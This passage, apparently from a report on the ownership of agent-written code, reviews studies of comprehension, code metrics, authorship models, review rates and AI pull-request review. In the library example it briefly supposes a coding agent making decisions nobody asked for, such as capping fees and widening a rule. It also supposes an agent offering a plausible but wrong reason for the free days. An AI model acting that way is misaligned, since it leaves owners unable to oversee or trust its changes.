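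*Beyond the Prompt* studied professional developers working on a larger system, an application of about 67,000 lines for organising golf competitions. In sessions of up to two and a quarter hours, they used Copilot's agent to build a form for setting up tournaments, and an interviewer then asked how they had approached each task and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the answers against each developer's own code. An explanation of the solution scored one out of four if it misstated a central mechanism, such as where data is stored, three if it was correct but narrow, and four if it was correct and covered much of the change.

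One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another developer's code passed only 31 tests, but that developer scored 10 out of 14. So working code and a good explanation can each occur without the other, though a sample of ten people is too small to show how often. Up to six of the 14 points are for a coherent account of the working process, so a developer who misunderstood the code could still earn those points by remembering the process well.

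### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the questions tested. Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge that people coding by hand picked up by getting stuck, and half of Balepur and colleagues' questions tested whether people recognised their own lines. Both kinds of question favour people who wrote the code. When a study uses an existing program, no participant wrote the lines being tested, so everyone has to learn them by reading. A student without Copilot may spend half an hour in a few files and still know little about the rest, so there is less understanding for Copilot to reduce.

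The tools differed too. Shen and Tamkin's assistant would write a whole solution, but only when asked, and some people spent up to six minutes writing a single question. The researchers think this time may have helped them learn, and they expect more harm from agents, which require less from the user. The comparison by Balepur and colleagues supports this, since students whose agent did the editing understood less than those who used a chatbot. However, the chatbot did not write solutions, and that restriction could explain the difference instead of the chat format. None of these studies compares an agent, an ordinary chatbot and no AI on the same task.

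The delay before the test explains little, because all the tests came soon after the work. Like the Rostock experiment, these studies do not show how much an owner would still know months later. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that a quiz minutes after a task may not predict long-term skill.

How people check the AI's output seems to matter, but the studies disagree about which kind of checking helps. Reading what an AI has written about code is apparently a poor substitute for working through the code. Qiao and colleagues divided their students into two halves by score. When using Copilot, the higher-scoring students went back an average of 10.8 times to look at the code after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring students. The lower-scoring students spent 24 percent of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the higher-scoring students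 spent 8 percent.

The four best performers in *Beyond the Prompt*, who passed many tests and explained their work well, spent only 1.5 percent of the session looking at source code. They watched the agent work for about a quarter of the time and tried out the running application more than the others. This may have been enough because the interviewer asked about the main mechanisms, which a person can follow from the agent's steps, while Qiao and colleagues asked about particular functions. Neither study can rule out that programming skill leads people both to check more and to understand more.

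### Three questions about one change

Suppose the library from the earlier examples no longer wants to charge borrowers for days when it is closed. The old `late_fee` function receives only a number of days, so the agent adds a function that counts the open days and passes the result on:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def chargeable_days(due, returned, closed):
    days = 0
    day = due + timedelta(days=1)
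    while day <= returned:
        if day not in closed:
            days = days + 1
        day = day + timedelta(days=1)
    return days
```

The function goes through the calendar from the day after the due date up to the day of return and skips every date on the list of closed days. The tests pass. A reviewer could now ask the developer three things.

**What does it do?** A book is due on Saturday, and the borrower returns it on Thursday. The library is closed on Sunday and Monday. What does the borrower pay? The function counts Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and `late_fee` allows three free days, so the borrower pays nothing. The old code would have charged 50 cents. Anyone who can trace a loop and knows both functions can answer this. A wrong answer shows that the developer has not followed the code, but a right answer doesn't show whether the library wants this result.

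**Why is it so?** Why do borrowers still get three free days? The library introduced them for books left in the unopened return box over long weekends. The new function already excludes closed days, so one free day would now be enough for such a book. The agent has made the rule more generous than anyone intended. No test fails, and the code doesn't give the reason for the three days. This question tests whether the developer has what Naur called the theory of the program, or at least noticed that the change affects an older decision.

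**What breaks if someone alters it?** Every January, a colleague deletes last year's dates from the list of closed days. What happens to a book that was due on 20 December and comes back on 5 January? The function no longer finds Christmas on the list, so it counts the holidays as open days and charges the borrower for them, without crashing. To see this, the developer has to connect ten lines of code with a list that somebody else maintains. This question is harder than the ones Balepur and colleagues asked about changes, because the change is outside the snippet.

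A developer might answer any one of these questions correctly and fail the other two. The questions also differ in how hard they are to mark. A computer can check the first answer by running the code, and the third by running it with a shortened list. To mark the second, a reviewer has to know the history of the return box or whom to ask about it.

### Questions before a merge

A team could ask such questions before it merges a change, and some software projects already require contributors to be able to explain what they submit. The evidence that this helps is indirect. *Beyond the Prompt* proposes that reviewers ask developers to explain a central mechanism or predict what the code will do in an unusual case, but describes the value of this in everyday work as untested. The newsletter advises authors to record their design decisions and the alternatives they rejected in the pull request.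 That advice fits the finding that people struggled most with "why" questions, but the experiment did not test whether writing reasons down helps. A proper trial would randomly assign the checks to some changes, then compare how many faults reached users and how long the owners took to repair them.

Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that announcing a test may not be enough to make people understand the code. All the participants knew a quiz was coming, yet four of them let the assistant write everything and scored 39 percent on average. But they had been asked to hurry and lost nothing by failing. A developer who must pass a quiz before a change can go ahead has more reason both to prepare and to cheat.

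Participants often cheated, even with little at stake. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, the researchers gave stricter warnings, but about 25 percent still used AI for the programming and for the quiz. This stopped only when the researchers moved to a platform that let them record screens. In a third pilot, participants scrolled back and forth through the quiz and worked out answers from code in other questions, so the researchers spread it over several pages.

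At work, developers can consult the agent that wrote the change when they are questioned about it. The agent can answer the first library question by running the code, and quite possibly the third by searching the repository. It might explain the three free days as a courtesy to borrowers, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the return box would have no reason to object. Written explanations in a pull request are the easiest to fake because the agent can write those too.

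The two people with the highest average score in the Anthropic trial had the assistant write their code and then questioned it about the result. If a developer does the same before a review and can then answer the reviewer's questions without help, the check has worked. A team might therefore allow any preparation and then hold a short conversation without tools, in which the reviewer picks the part of the change to discuss.

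Such a conversation requires a reviewer who understands the change well enough to judge the answers. A language model can write the questions instead, as in the study by Balepur and colleagues, but somebody has to check that they aren't trivial. In that study, two students answered recall questions about programs they had never seen. They got 38 percent right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away. A team could test its own quizzes the same way, by giving them to a colleague who hasn't read the change and discarding any quiz the colleague passes.

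A short quiz is also an unreliable measure of one person's understanding. If a team asks three questions and requires three correct answers, a developer who could answer 80 percent of all reasonable questions about a change fails about 49 percent of the time. If two correct answers are enough, a developer who could answer only half of those questions passes half the time. More questions would distinguish the two developers better but would take longer.

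Qiao and colleagues allowed ten minutes for eight questions. A test of that length would use up nearly all the time Copilot had saved their students on the first part of each feature, which was just under eleven minutes. For a developer who merges twenty agent-written changes a day, ten minutes per change would come to more than three hours, not counting the reviewer's time. Testing a random tenth of the changes would take about 20 minutes a day, and developers couldn't know in advance which changes to prepare for. Most poorly understood changes would still get through, but over a few months the team could see whether its understanding was getting worse.

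The team could ask further questions about the changes where a lack of understanding would do the most harm. The newsletter recommends extra scrutiny where AI performs best, such as test suites and routine code, because people understood least there. That seems a poor use of an owner's time for routine code behind a stable boundary, but more worthwhile for test suites. When an agent has written both the code and its tests, the owner's idea of what the library should do may be the only independent check left.

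## Estimating understanding from code metrics and repository records

Quizzes and planted faults take someone minutes for every change, and a large company may own millions of lines of code. Estimating understanding from data the company already has would take much less time. The code might show how hard it is to understand, and the repository's history shows who changed what and when.

### 121 metrics and 63 readers

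A code metric is a number that a tool calculates from a program, such as its length or number of branches. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) checked 121 metrics against what people understood. Of these, 105 described the code, including the length of its lines and names, and 11 described the documentation. The other five, such as years of Java experience, were meant to capture what a reader is likely to know.

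The researchers used an algorithm to pick 50 methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known Java systems. The algorithm chose methods that differed as much as possible on the metrics, so that any relationship between the metrics and understanding would be easier to detect. The 63 participants, mostly bachelor's students but including 13 professionals, each received up to eight methods. They could look at related code and search the web. For each method, they clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". If they said they understood it, the code was hidden and they answered three questions: what a name in it meant, what a call to another part of the system did, and why the method used a certain outside component.

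This produced 444 evaluations. For each one, the researchers recorded whether the person claimed to understand the method, how long they took, and how many questions they got right. They also combined speed and correctness into one score and noted when someone claimed to understand a method but got fewer than two answers right. That happened in about a fifth of the evaluations.

None of the metrics was useful in practice. The researchers removed metrics that nearly duplicated others, which left 73, and 51 of these had little or no correlation with any measure of understanding. The highest correlation was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree completely. An earlier version of the study, with 324 evaluations, had found ten metrics that correlated weakly with reading time. Only one of those correlations remained in the larger sample, so the other nine were probably due to chance.

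Combining the metrics helped somewhat. The best statistical model's predictions correlated at 0.37 with the share of correct answers, but they were still off by about one answer in three on average. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average reading time was less than two and a half minutes.

One reason for the failure is that readers differ. The share of correct answers varied slightly more between people who read the same method than between methods read by the same person. A metric calculated from the code is the same for everyone, so it can't explain the differences between readers. Years of experience explained little of them, because a developer may have written Java for ten years without ever touching a database. In follow-up interviews about one method, three of five developers said that understanding it required a good knowledge of SQL dialects (variants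 of a database language). Scalabrino and colleagues suggest measuring experience with specific topics rather than total years.

The study may also have made the metrics look a little worse than they are. Three questions give only a rough measure of understanding, and the methods were too similar in length to show much about whether length matters. They did differ in difficulty, with average combined scores ranging from 0.06 for the hardest to 0.74 for the easiest, on a scale of 0 to 1. Four of the five developers interviewed failed to understand the hardest method, yet two of the five called it understandable.

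### Scoring the library's code

In 2017, the company Sonar introduced Cognitive Complexity, a metric designed specifically to capture how hard code is to understand. It adds one point for each break in the straight run of the program, such as a loop or a condition, and another point for every level at which that break sits inside other loops or conditions. Here is the score for the library's `late_fee` function:

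```python
def late_fee(days_late, price):
    grace = 3
    if days_late <= grace:                  # +1
        return 0
    fee = 0
    for day in range(days_late - grace):    # +1
        fee = fee + 25
        if fee >= price:                    # +2 (inside the loop)
            return price
    return fee
```

The total is 4, so Sonar's tool would not flag the function, since its default threshold is 15. The agent's later function, `chargeable_days`, has one loop with one condition inside it and scores 3. It is simpler by this metric, but only `chargeable_days` has the unintended effect on the free days, which the metric can't detect.

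For *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020), Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner tested the metric on data from ten earlier experiments, which covered 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. They calculated its correlation with each measure of understanding separately, because nobody knew how the measures were related.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation with the metric | Range |
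|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer over code with a high score and found it harder, but they got almost as many answers right as they did for code with a low score. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think readers may have compensated by spending more time on difficult code. If so, the metric predicts how much work it takes to understand the code. The score is the same whether the owner did that work or approved the change after a glance.

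The correlation of 0.54 is much higher than any Scalabrino and colleagues found, but the two studies calculated their figures differently. Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the results for each piece of code, which cancels out most of the differences between readers. Scalabrino and colleagues compared the metrics with single evaluations. They also reported a type of correlation that gives lower numbers for the same relationship, so their 0.16 corresponds to about 0.25 in the table. A team deciding which functions to simplify needs an average over readers, but that average is less helpful for finding out whether a particular owner understands a function.

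The metric has also barely been tested on the complex code where it would matter most. Only two of the ten experiments included any code above Sonar's threshold of 15, so Muñoz Barón and colleagues could not say at what score code becomes too complex. Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not show whether anyone understood the code, because people can know difficult code well and leave simple code unread.

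### Who changed what

Each saved change to a repository, or commit, includes a name and a date, which researchers have used to estimate who knows which files. The best-known measure based on these estimates is the truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a common way to calculate a project's truck factor. A program identifies the experts for each file, then repeatedly removes the developer who is an expert on the most files until more than half the files have no expert left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. When Avelino and colleagues applied this method to 133 popular projects in 2016, about two thirds had a truck factor of one or two.

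To find the experts, the program needs a rule that turns commits into knowledge. Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, proposed such a rule for developers who face thousands of incoming changes a day and have to choose which ones to check closely. Part of it is the degree of authorship. The version used for whole files has these weights, according to a preprint that a post in a Linux forum quotes:

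```text
authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)
```

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of later changes they made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Because of the logarithm, the first few changes by others reduce the score more than later ones do.

Suppose Ana created the library's fee file and changed it four times, and her colleague Ben then made twenty changes. Ana scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.656 − 0.977, or about 4.1. Ben also starts with 3.293 but doesn't get the 1.098 for creating the file. His twenty changes add 3.28 and Ana's four lower his score by about 0.5, so he scores about 6.1. If only the highest scorer counts as an expert, Ben is now the file's only expert.

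The full degree-of-knowledge score adds a term for how much a developer has worked with the code in their editor, which can include reading it. In the example, Ana would get some credit if she regularly opened the file to answer librarians' questions, which commits would not show.

It is hard to say how well such rules work, because researchers have often checked them against developers' ratings of their own knowledge. In *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (2022), developers rated their knowledge of files from 1 to 5, and anyone who answered 4 or 5 counted as an expert. In the Rostock experiment, such ratings only roughly matched how people did on the test.

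### How familiarity fades

The authorship formula contains no dates, so if nobody changes the fee file for three years, Ana's score stays at 4.1, however much she has forgotten. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how fast developers forget. They asked 60 open-source developers to pick a file they had worked on and, without looking at it first, rate how well they still knew it. They then compared the ratings with the project's records.

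They used a formula based on the work of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in which R is the share of knowledge that remains after t days:

```text
R = e^(−t/s)
```

The variable s measures the strength of the memory. The median s was 65 among the 27 developers who had committed to their file on only one day. With that value, a developer who writes a file and never returns to it keeps about 63 percent of their original familiarity after 30 days, half after 45 days and a quarter after 90.

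Developers who had returned to a file remembered it better. Their familiarity with a file correlated with the number of days on which they had committed to it (0.67) and with the share of its lines they had written (0.55). It had practically no correlation with how closely they said they tracked other people's changes (0.04). This could matter for owners of agent-written code, whose main contact with it may be following changes they did not write. But Krüger and colleagues point out that some participants may have understood tracking as studying the changes and others as reading notifications.

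The 65-day figure is a rough guess. Krüger and colleagues calculated it from a small group's opinions about their own memory, then compared the curve with those same answers. When they asked directly how many days it would take before developers remembered only a file's structure and purpose, the median answer was 30. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) sets out a plan to study forgetting without asking developers, by checking whether code metrics get worse after a developer returns from a break. That would measure a possible consequence of forgetting, and the code could also get worse because the developer came back to a harder task.

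### When an agent writes the commit

All these calculations assume that people learn something about code by changing it. This was never entirely true, but it was reasonable when people had to write most of the lines. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that coding agents have made the assumption untenable. If a person merges an agent's work, the commit may carry their name whether they studied the code or approved it unread.

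Suppose an agent wrote Ben's twenty changes to the fee file and he read none of them. His score would still be 6.1, so the formula would classify him as the expert on a file that only Ana has thought about. Each further change he merged unread would raise his score and lower hers.

The truck factor can then be badly wrong. Say the lending system has ten files and, according to the records, Ben is the expert on five, Ana on three and Carla on two. If Ben leaves, exactly half the files are abandoned. If Ana leaves as well, eight are abandoned, which is more than half, so the truck factor is two. But if Ben never understood his five files, they are already abandoned, and the real truck factor is one because Ana's departure alone would bring the total to eight.

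The forgetting curve has a similar problem. It gives the share of a developer's original familiarity that remains after some time, but a developer who approved a file without reading it had little familiarity to begin with.

Wheeler goes further and claims that a person's commit record now carries no information about what they understand. He offers no new data, and the Rostock experiment suggests the claim is too strong, since participants found faults much faster in LLM-assisted code than in unseen code. But a developer who hands a whole task to an agent may learn less from the task. Commits probably still carry some information about understanding in teams that work closely with their tools, and very little in teams that merge most changes unread. The repository alone doesn't show which kind of team it belongs to.

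### Comments, edits and reading time

Wheeler also rejects repairing the estimate by giving more weight to commits that somebody reviewed thoroughly or spent a long time on. He argues that a developer can leave a large record on code they don't understand and none on code they have studied, and that no weighting can restore information missing from the record. That holds for commits, but review comments and editor logs add information that commits lack. Fritz and colleagues included interaction with the code for this reason, and Wheeler himself notes that it revealed knowledge the authorship record had missed. Tests are still needed to show whether these signals work well enough for agent-written code.

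Review comments have the weakest support as a measure of understanding. A comment asking what happens to a donated book without a price is good evidence that somebody thought about the change. But a reviewer who understands a change may have nothing to say about it, and an agent can write a long list of comments in seconds. Wheeler cites no study that compares the depth of a review with the reviewer's score on a comprehension test.

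The Rostock participants who kept more of the model's code were slower to find faults, which weakly supports counting edits after generation as a measure of understanding. In a live repository, though, edits are hard to interpret, because a developer who rewrites an agent's function three times may know it very well or may be guessing. Wheeler describes a 2026 report by the analytics company Faros, which found a sharp rise in deletions relative to additions in recently merged code. The report offers three possible explanations: generated code had failed and needed rework, teams were doing overdue cleanup, or engineers were returning to code they had never liked. It concedes that the figures don't show which is correct.

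Reading time is more promising, but the evidence conflicts. Among the students Qiao and colleagues studied, those who returned to the code tended to score higher, but the best performers in *Beyond the Prompt* hardly looked at it. An editor that recorded only how long a file was open would also count time when nobody was reading it, and more people might leave files open unread if their employer used the number to decide who may approve changes.

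None of the three signals has been shown to predict how well owners of a large agent-written system can explain or repair it. Wheeler considers some measures of comprehension valid for one person and a short piece of code, including one from 2025 based on reading behaviour, but knows of none for a whole system and team. He predicts that AI-heavy projects with a healthy truck factor but poor measured comprehension will take longer to fix unfamiliar failures, and says nobody can test this until comprehension can be measured at that scale. Researchers could run a smaller trial without such a measure, by planting failures in a copy of one system and testing whether commits, edits or reading time predict which owners find the causes fastest.

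### Eye tracking and brain imaging

In the laboratory, researchers can observe reading more closely with an eye tracker, which uses a camera to record where a person looks, for how long, and how often they return to a line. This would show whether a reviewer looked at the condition `fee >= price`, which an editor's log can't. But researchers still couldn't tell whether the reviewer understood the condition, since a long look may be a sign of careful thought or of confusion.

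In one of the ten experiments analyzed by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 16 students read 12 short pieces of Java during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. The experiment measured how far activity fell in certain regions, as a sign of concentration. The correlations between these drops and the code's Cognitive Complexity ranged from −0.20 to 0.20 and averaged zero, though 12 pieces of code are too few to rule out a relationship.

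A person in a scanner has to lie still and read from a small display, so the method suits short snippets better than an afternoon's work in a repository. It also measures effort, and a reader can concentrate hard and still misunderstand the code. Companies could more easily put eye trackers on developers' desks than use scanners, but they would be recording their employees' gaze all day and would still need comprehension tests to interpret the recordings.

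## How much code a reviewer can read

Review before the merge may be the first time anyone reads code that an agent wrote. Researchers have studied how much code people can read in a review since the 1970s, and they usually measure it as a review rate, the number of lines a reviewer reads per hour. At 150 lines an hour, a reviewer spends four minutes on the ten lines of `late_fee`. At 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer spends 36 seconds on them, which is barely enough to follow the loop and leaves no time to consider that a donated book might have no price.

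### Review rates from 1976 to 2009

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure for reviews at IBM. Four people take part: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each first studies the material alone. Then they meet, and one of them paraphrases it aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch, while the group looks for errors. They record the errors but don't discuss solutions. Fagan advised against meetings of more than two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that.

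For operating system code, he gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, as conservative starting points for planning. At those rates, a thousand lines take each person almost 15 hours and the team almost 59. An inspector who did nothing else would get through about 550 lines in an eight-hour day.

Inspections of business software went much faster. At the insurance company Aetna, three to five people inspected a COBOL program of 4,439 statements, covering 709 statements an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting. The design and code inspections found 82 percent of all the errors discovered by the time the program had been in use for six months. That figure comes from one program and leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The gap between the two sets of rates suggests that no single rate fits all code.

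Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, asked whether people who read more slowly find more defects. Their data came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers record the time they spend on each step and every defect they find, so the share of known defects that a review missed can be calculated. In two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, review rate affected that share even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. Programmers who kept to the recommended 200 lines an hour or less found more than half the defects in their code. They were checking their own work, so they already knew what the code was for, but they still missed many defects. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from similar courses, reports that design reviews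 caught 53 percent of the defects programmers had made while designing.

The limits that developers quote most often come from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews* is SmartBear's own account of how 50 developers at Cisco used its tool for ten months to review every change to a conferencing product. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. SmartBear's founder told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that the tool collected the data, so there were no meetings, printouts or stopwatches.

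Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and SmartBear set an absolute maximum of 400 lines per review. It recommended reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. In 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. SmartBear concluded that anyone going through more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

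These thresholds are less exact than they look. Nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so a fast review of a long change may have found few because there were few to find, for instance if the change only renamed something in a hundred places. Some reviews may have been slow because the reviewer found ten defects and had to write them all up. SmartBear also says to expect about 15 defects per hour of review. A reviewer who finds 15 an hour at any speed will report 100 per thousand lines when reading 150 lines an hour and 30 when reading 500, so the graph would fall steeply even if there were no speed at which attention breaks down. The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, so a few enormous changes may have shaped the result.

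### Old rates and AI-written code

The oldest of these rates are fifty years old, and all come from code that people wrote. A line of modern Python can do the work of many lines of COBOL, which should slow a reader down, while better search tools and automatic tests should help. It isn't clear which effect is larger. AI-written code may also need slower reading than its tidy appearance suggests. ITPro reports on a survey of developers by Sonar, which has a commercial interest in the results. In it, 61 percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38 percent said AI code took more effort to review than code from colleagues.

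A more basic limitation is that all three sources judged reviews by the defects people found, not by how well they understood the code. Pennington's programmers studied their program at about 270 lines an hour, well within SmartBear's limit, but they understood its goals better only after modifying it. A reviewer who keeps to the recommended rate may therefore find a fair number of defects and still poorly understand what the program is for.

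People who set their own pace can read much faster. Readers in the experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues averaged more than 700 lines an hour, and sometimes overestimated how much they had understood. Newer studies of code review seldom allow even a rough estimate of reading speed, because they record how long a pull request stayed open. A pull request may stay open for two days but be read for only five minutes.

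In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews that SmartBear studied, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had mostly found their own mistakes while writing the notes. The notes did not seem to have kept reviewers from checking other things, since many reviewers argued with the notes or looked well beyond them. When an agent summarizes its own change, no person has gone back over the code to write the summary, so the reviewer gets notes without the benefit that SmartBear credited to them. Kaufman and Murali's experiment also suggests that even a poor explanation can raise a reader's confidence.

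### Why teams review code

Few companies adopted Fagan's procedure widely. In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) attribute this to complaints about time and cost. Most teams now use a lighter form of review, in which one or two colleagues read a pull request on their own when they have time.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied this lighter form of review at Microsoft. They observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and sorted hundreds of review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but fewer comments were about defects than this suggests. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept team members aware of each other's work and led to better solutions. The main difficulty was understanding the change. Reviewers had to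 find out what it was for and how it affected the rest of the system before they could comment usefully.

Suppose Ben reviews Ana's change to the library's fee rules and asks why there are three free days. Ana tells him about the return box. Two people now know the reason for the number, so the team could cope better if Ana left, even though Ben found no defect. If an agent wrote the change at Ana's request, she can still answer as long as she already knew about the return box. But she may have no answer for a decision the agent made by itself, such as capping the fee at the price of the book.

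An automated reviewer can take over part of the search for defects, but the team learns nothing from it unless somebody reads and thinks about its comments. When a company replaces human reviews with automated ones, its defect figures may therefore stay the same while fewer people know how the system works.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through such a change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI tools with no budget limit. It gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

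The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, and controlled for whatever affected the entire company in a given month, they estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.46 times its former level, which is only part of the increase. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

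The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The average load per reviewer roughly doubled, and the reviews changed.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
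| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Based on the shares in the table and the growth in volume, the company's reviewers commented on perhaps 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

A silent approval is hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to object to, or may have clicked the button after a glance. The older review rates help to judge how much careful reading was possible. Developers at the company changed an average of 5,246 lines each per month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. If colleagues read all of each other's changes, every developer would need this many hours a month:

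| Lines read per hour | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (Fagan's rate for meetings about operating-system code) | 35 | 83 |
| 200 (the rate Kemerer and Paulk tested) | 26 | 63 |
| 400 (within SmartBear's limit) | 13 | 31 |
| 1,000 (probably not reading, according to SmartBear) | 5 | 13 |

At Fagan's rate, reading would take up half of a working month. The table overstates the burden because very long changes raise the average, and some of those consist of tool-generated files that nobody needs to read closely. Forty-four pull requests of the median length come to about 2,700 lines, which would take about seven hours to read at 400 lines an hour. So a developer could properly read a colleague's typical changes, but a reviewer who quickly approves a very long one has almost certainly not read it all.

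AI-written changes also took longer to get through review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the end, and 22 percent longer in total. They received about 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers see this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with these changes, not that authors had more to redo. Reviewers may instead have needed more questions answered before they understood the code. The labeled changes may also have been harder in ways that adjusting for size doesn't account for.

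Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours in 2025, but this threshold fell again in early 2026. Reviewers had not caught up, since the threshold for pull requests with a written human comment was still around 73 hours in 2026, down from a peak near 114 but above the 63 hours before the rise. Overall times fell because the company let more changes skip human review, partly by having an automated system approve them.

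He and colleagues call their results an upper envelope, meaning that most companies should expect smaller gains. The firm they studied had unlimited tool budgets, strong pressure from the top and a lot of new code. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent. In older ones, the estimate was 12 percent and could be due to chance. Smaller gains in output don't necessarily make reviewing easier, because a firm with an old codebase may produce fewer changes that each take longer to understand.

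### What a flat revert rate leaves out

At the company, He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in code quality, though they say slower damage remains possible. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author opened more bug fixes and more new features in the same repository than after other changes, and the two increases were about the same size.

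The merge rate is weak evidence, as they point out, because the company had made approval easier. Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge, but somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. For example, if `late_fee` never charges for donated books, the library loses a little money and no borrower complains, so the fault may go unnoticed. Poor understanding can even lower the revert rate, because a team that can't tell which change caused a problem can't revert it.

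Developers may also be fixing more bugs and reverting fewer changes. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The increase would be good if developers were fixing old defects, but bad if they were fixing new ones. He et al. could not tell which because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. They also sorted pull requests by title, which could skew the counts if AI tools title the same work differently from people.

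Even a perfect measure of faults would not show whether the owners understood their code. If an agent writes correct code that nobody reads, there is nothing to revert, but nobody can explain the code. This gap in understanding appears only when an owner has to work on the code, for example to find the cause of a failure at night or to exempt the closed days from the fee. If the agent can do those jobs too, the gap may stay hidden until a request depends on a reason nobody wrote down. To detect it earlier, the company would have to test its developers on code they had approved, and could compare the results for changes approved silently with those for changes approved with comments.

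### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

Studies of public repositories cover many more teams, though in less depth. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, all from projects with at least 100 stars. Sixty-one percent of the pull requests had no review.

Many human-written changes on GitHub also go unreviewed, so Duma and colleagues looked at repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people. In those repositories, 29 percent of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35 percent of the human ones. Automated tools did much of the reviewing in both groups. A person wrote at least one review comment on 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the human ones.

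The difference is in what people wrote. On agents' pull requests, 26 percent of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on human pull requests. An instruction like this shows that a person was present, but not that they had assessed the code. The comments classed as human review are no better evidence of assessment, because the study's classifier put everything there except instructions to AI tools and commands to other automated systems. Even "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", counted as review. A company that treats the number of comments as proof of oversight would be counting these too.

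*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In the company study, the number of rounds was the same. The results may differ because the company study held the author, the month and the size of the change constant. The setting may also explain the difference, since a maintainer of a public project often doesn't know the person behind an agent and can't settle a question in person.

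*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, and this share hardly changed from early 2024 on. For pull requests with such traces, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very productive people merge many AI-written changes without review.

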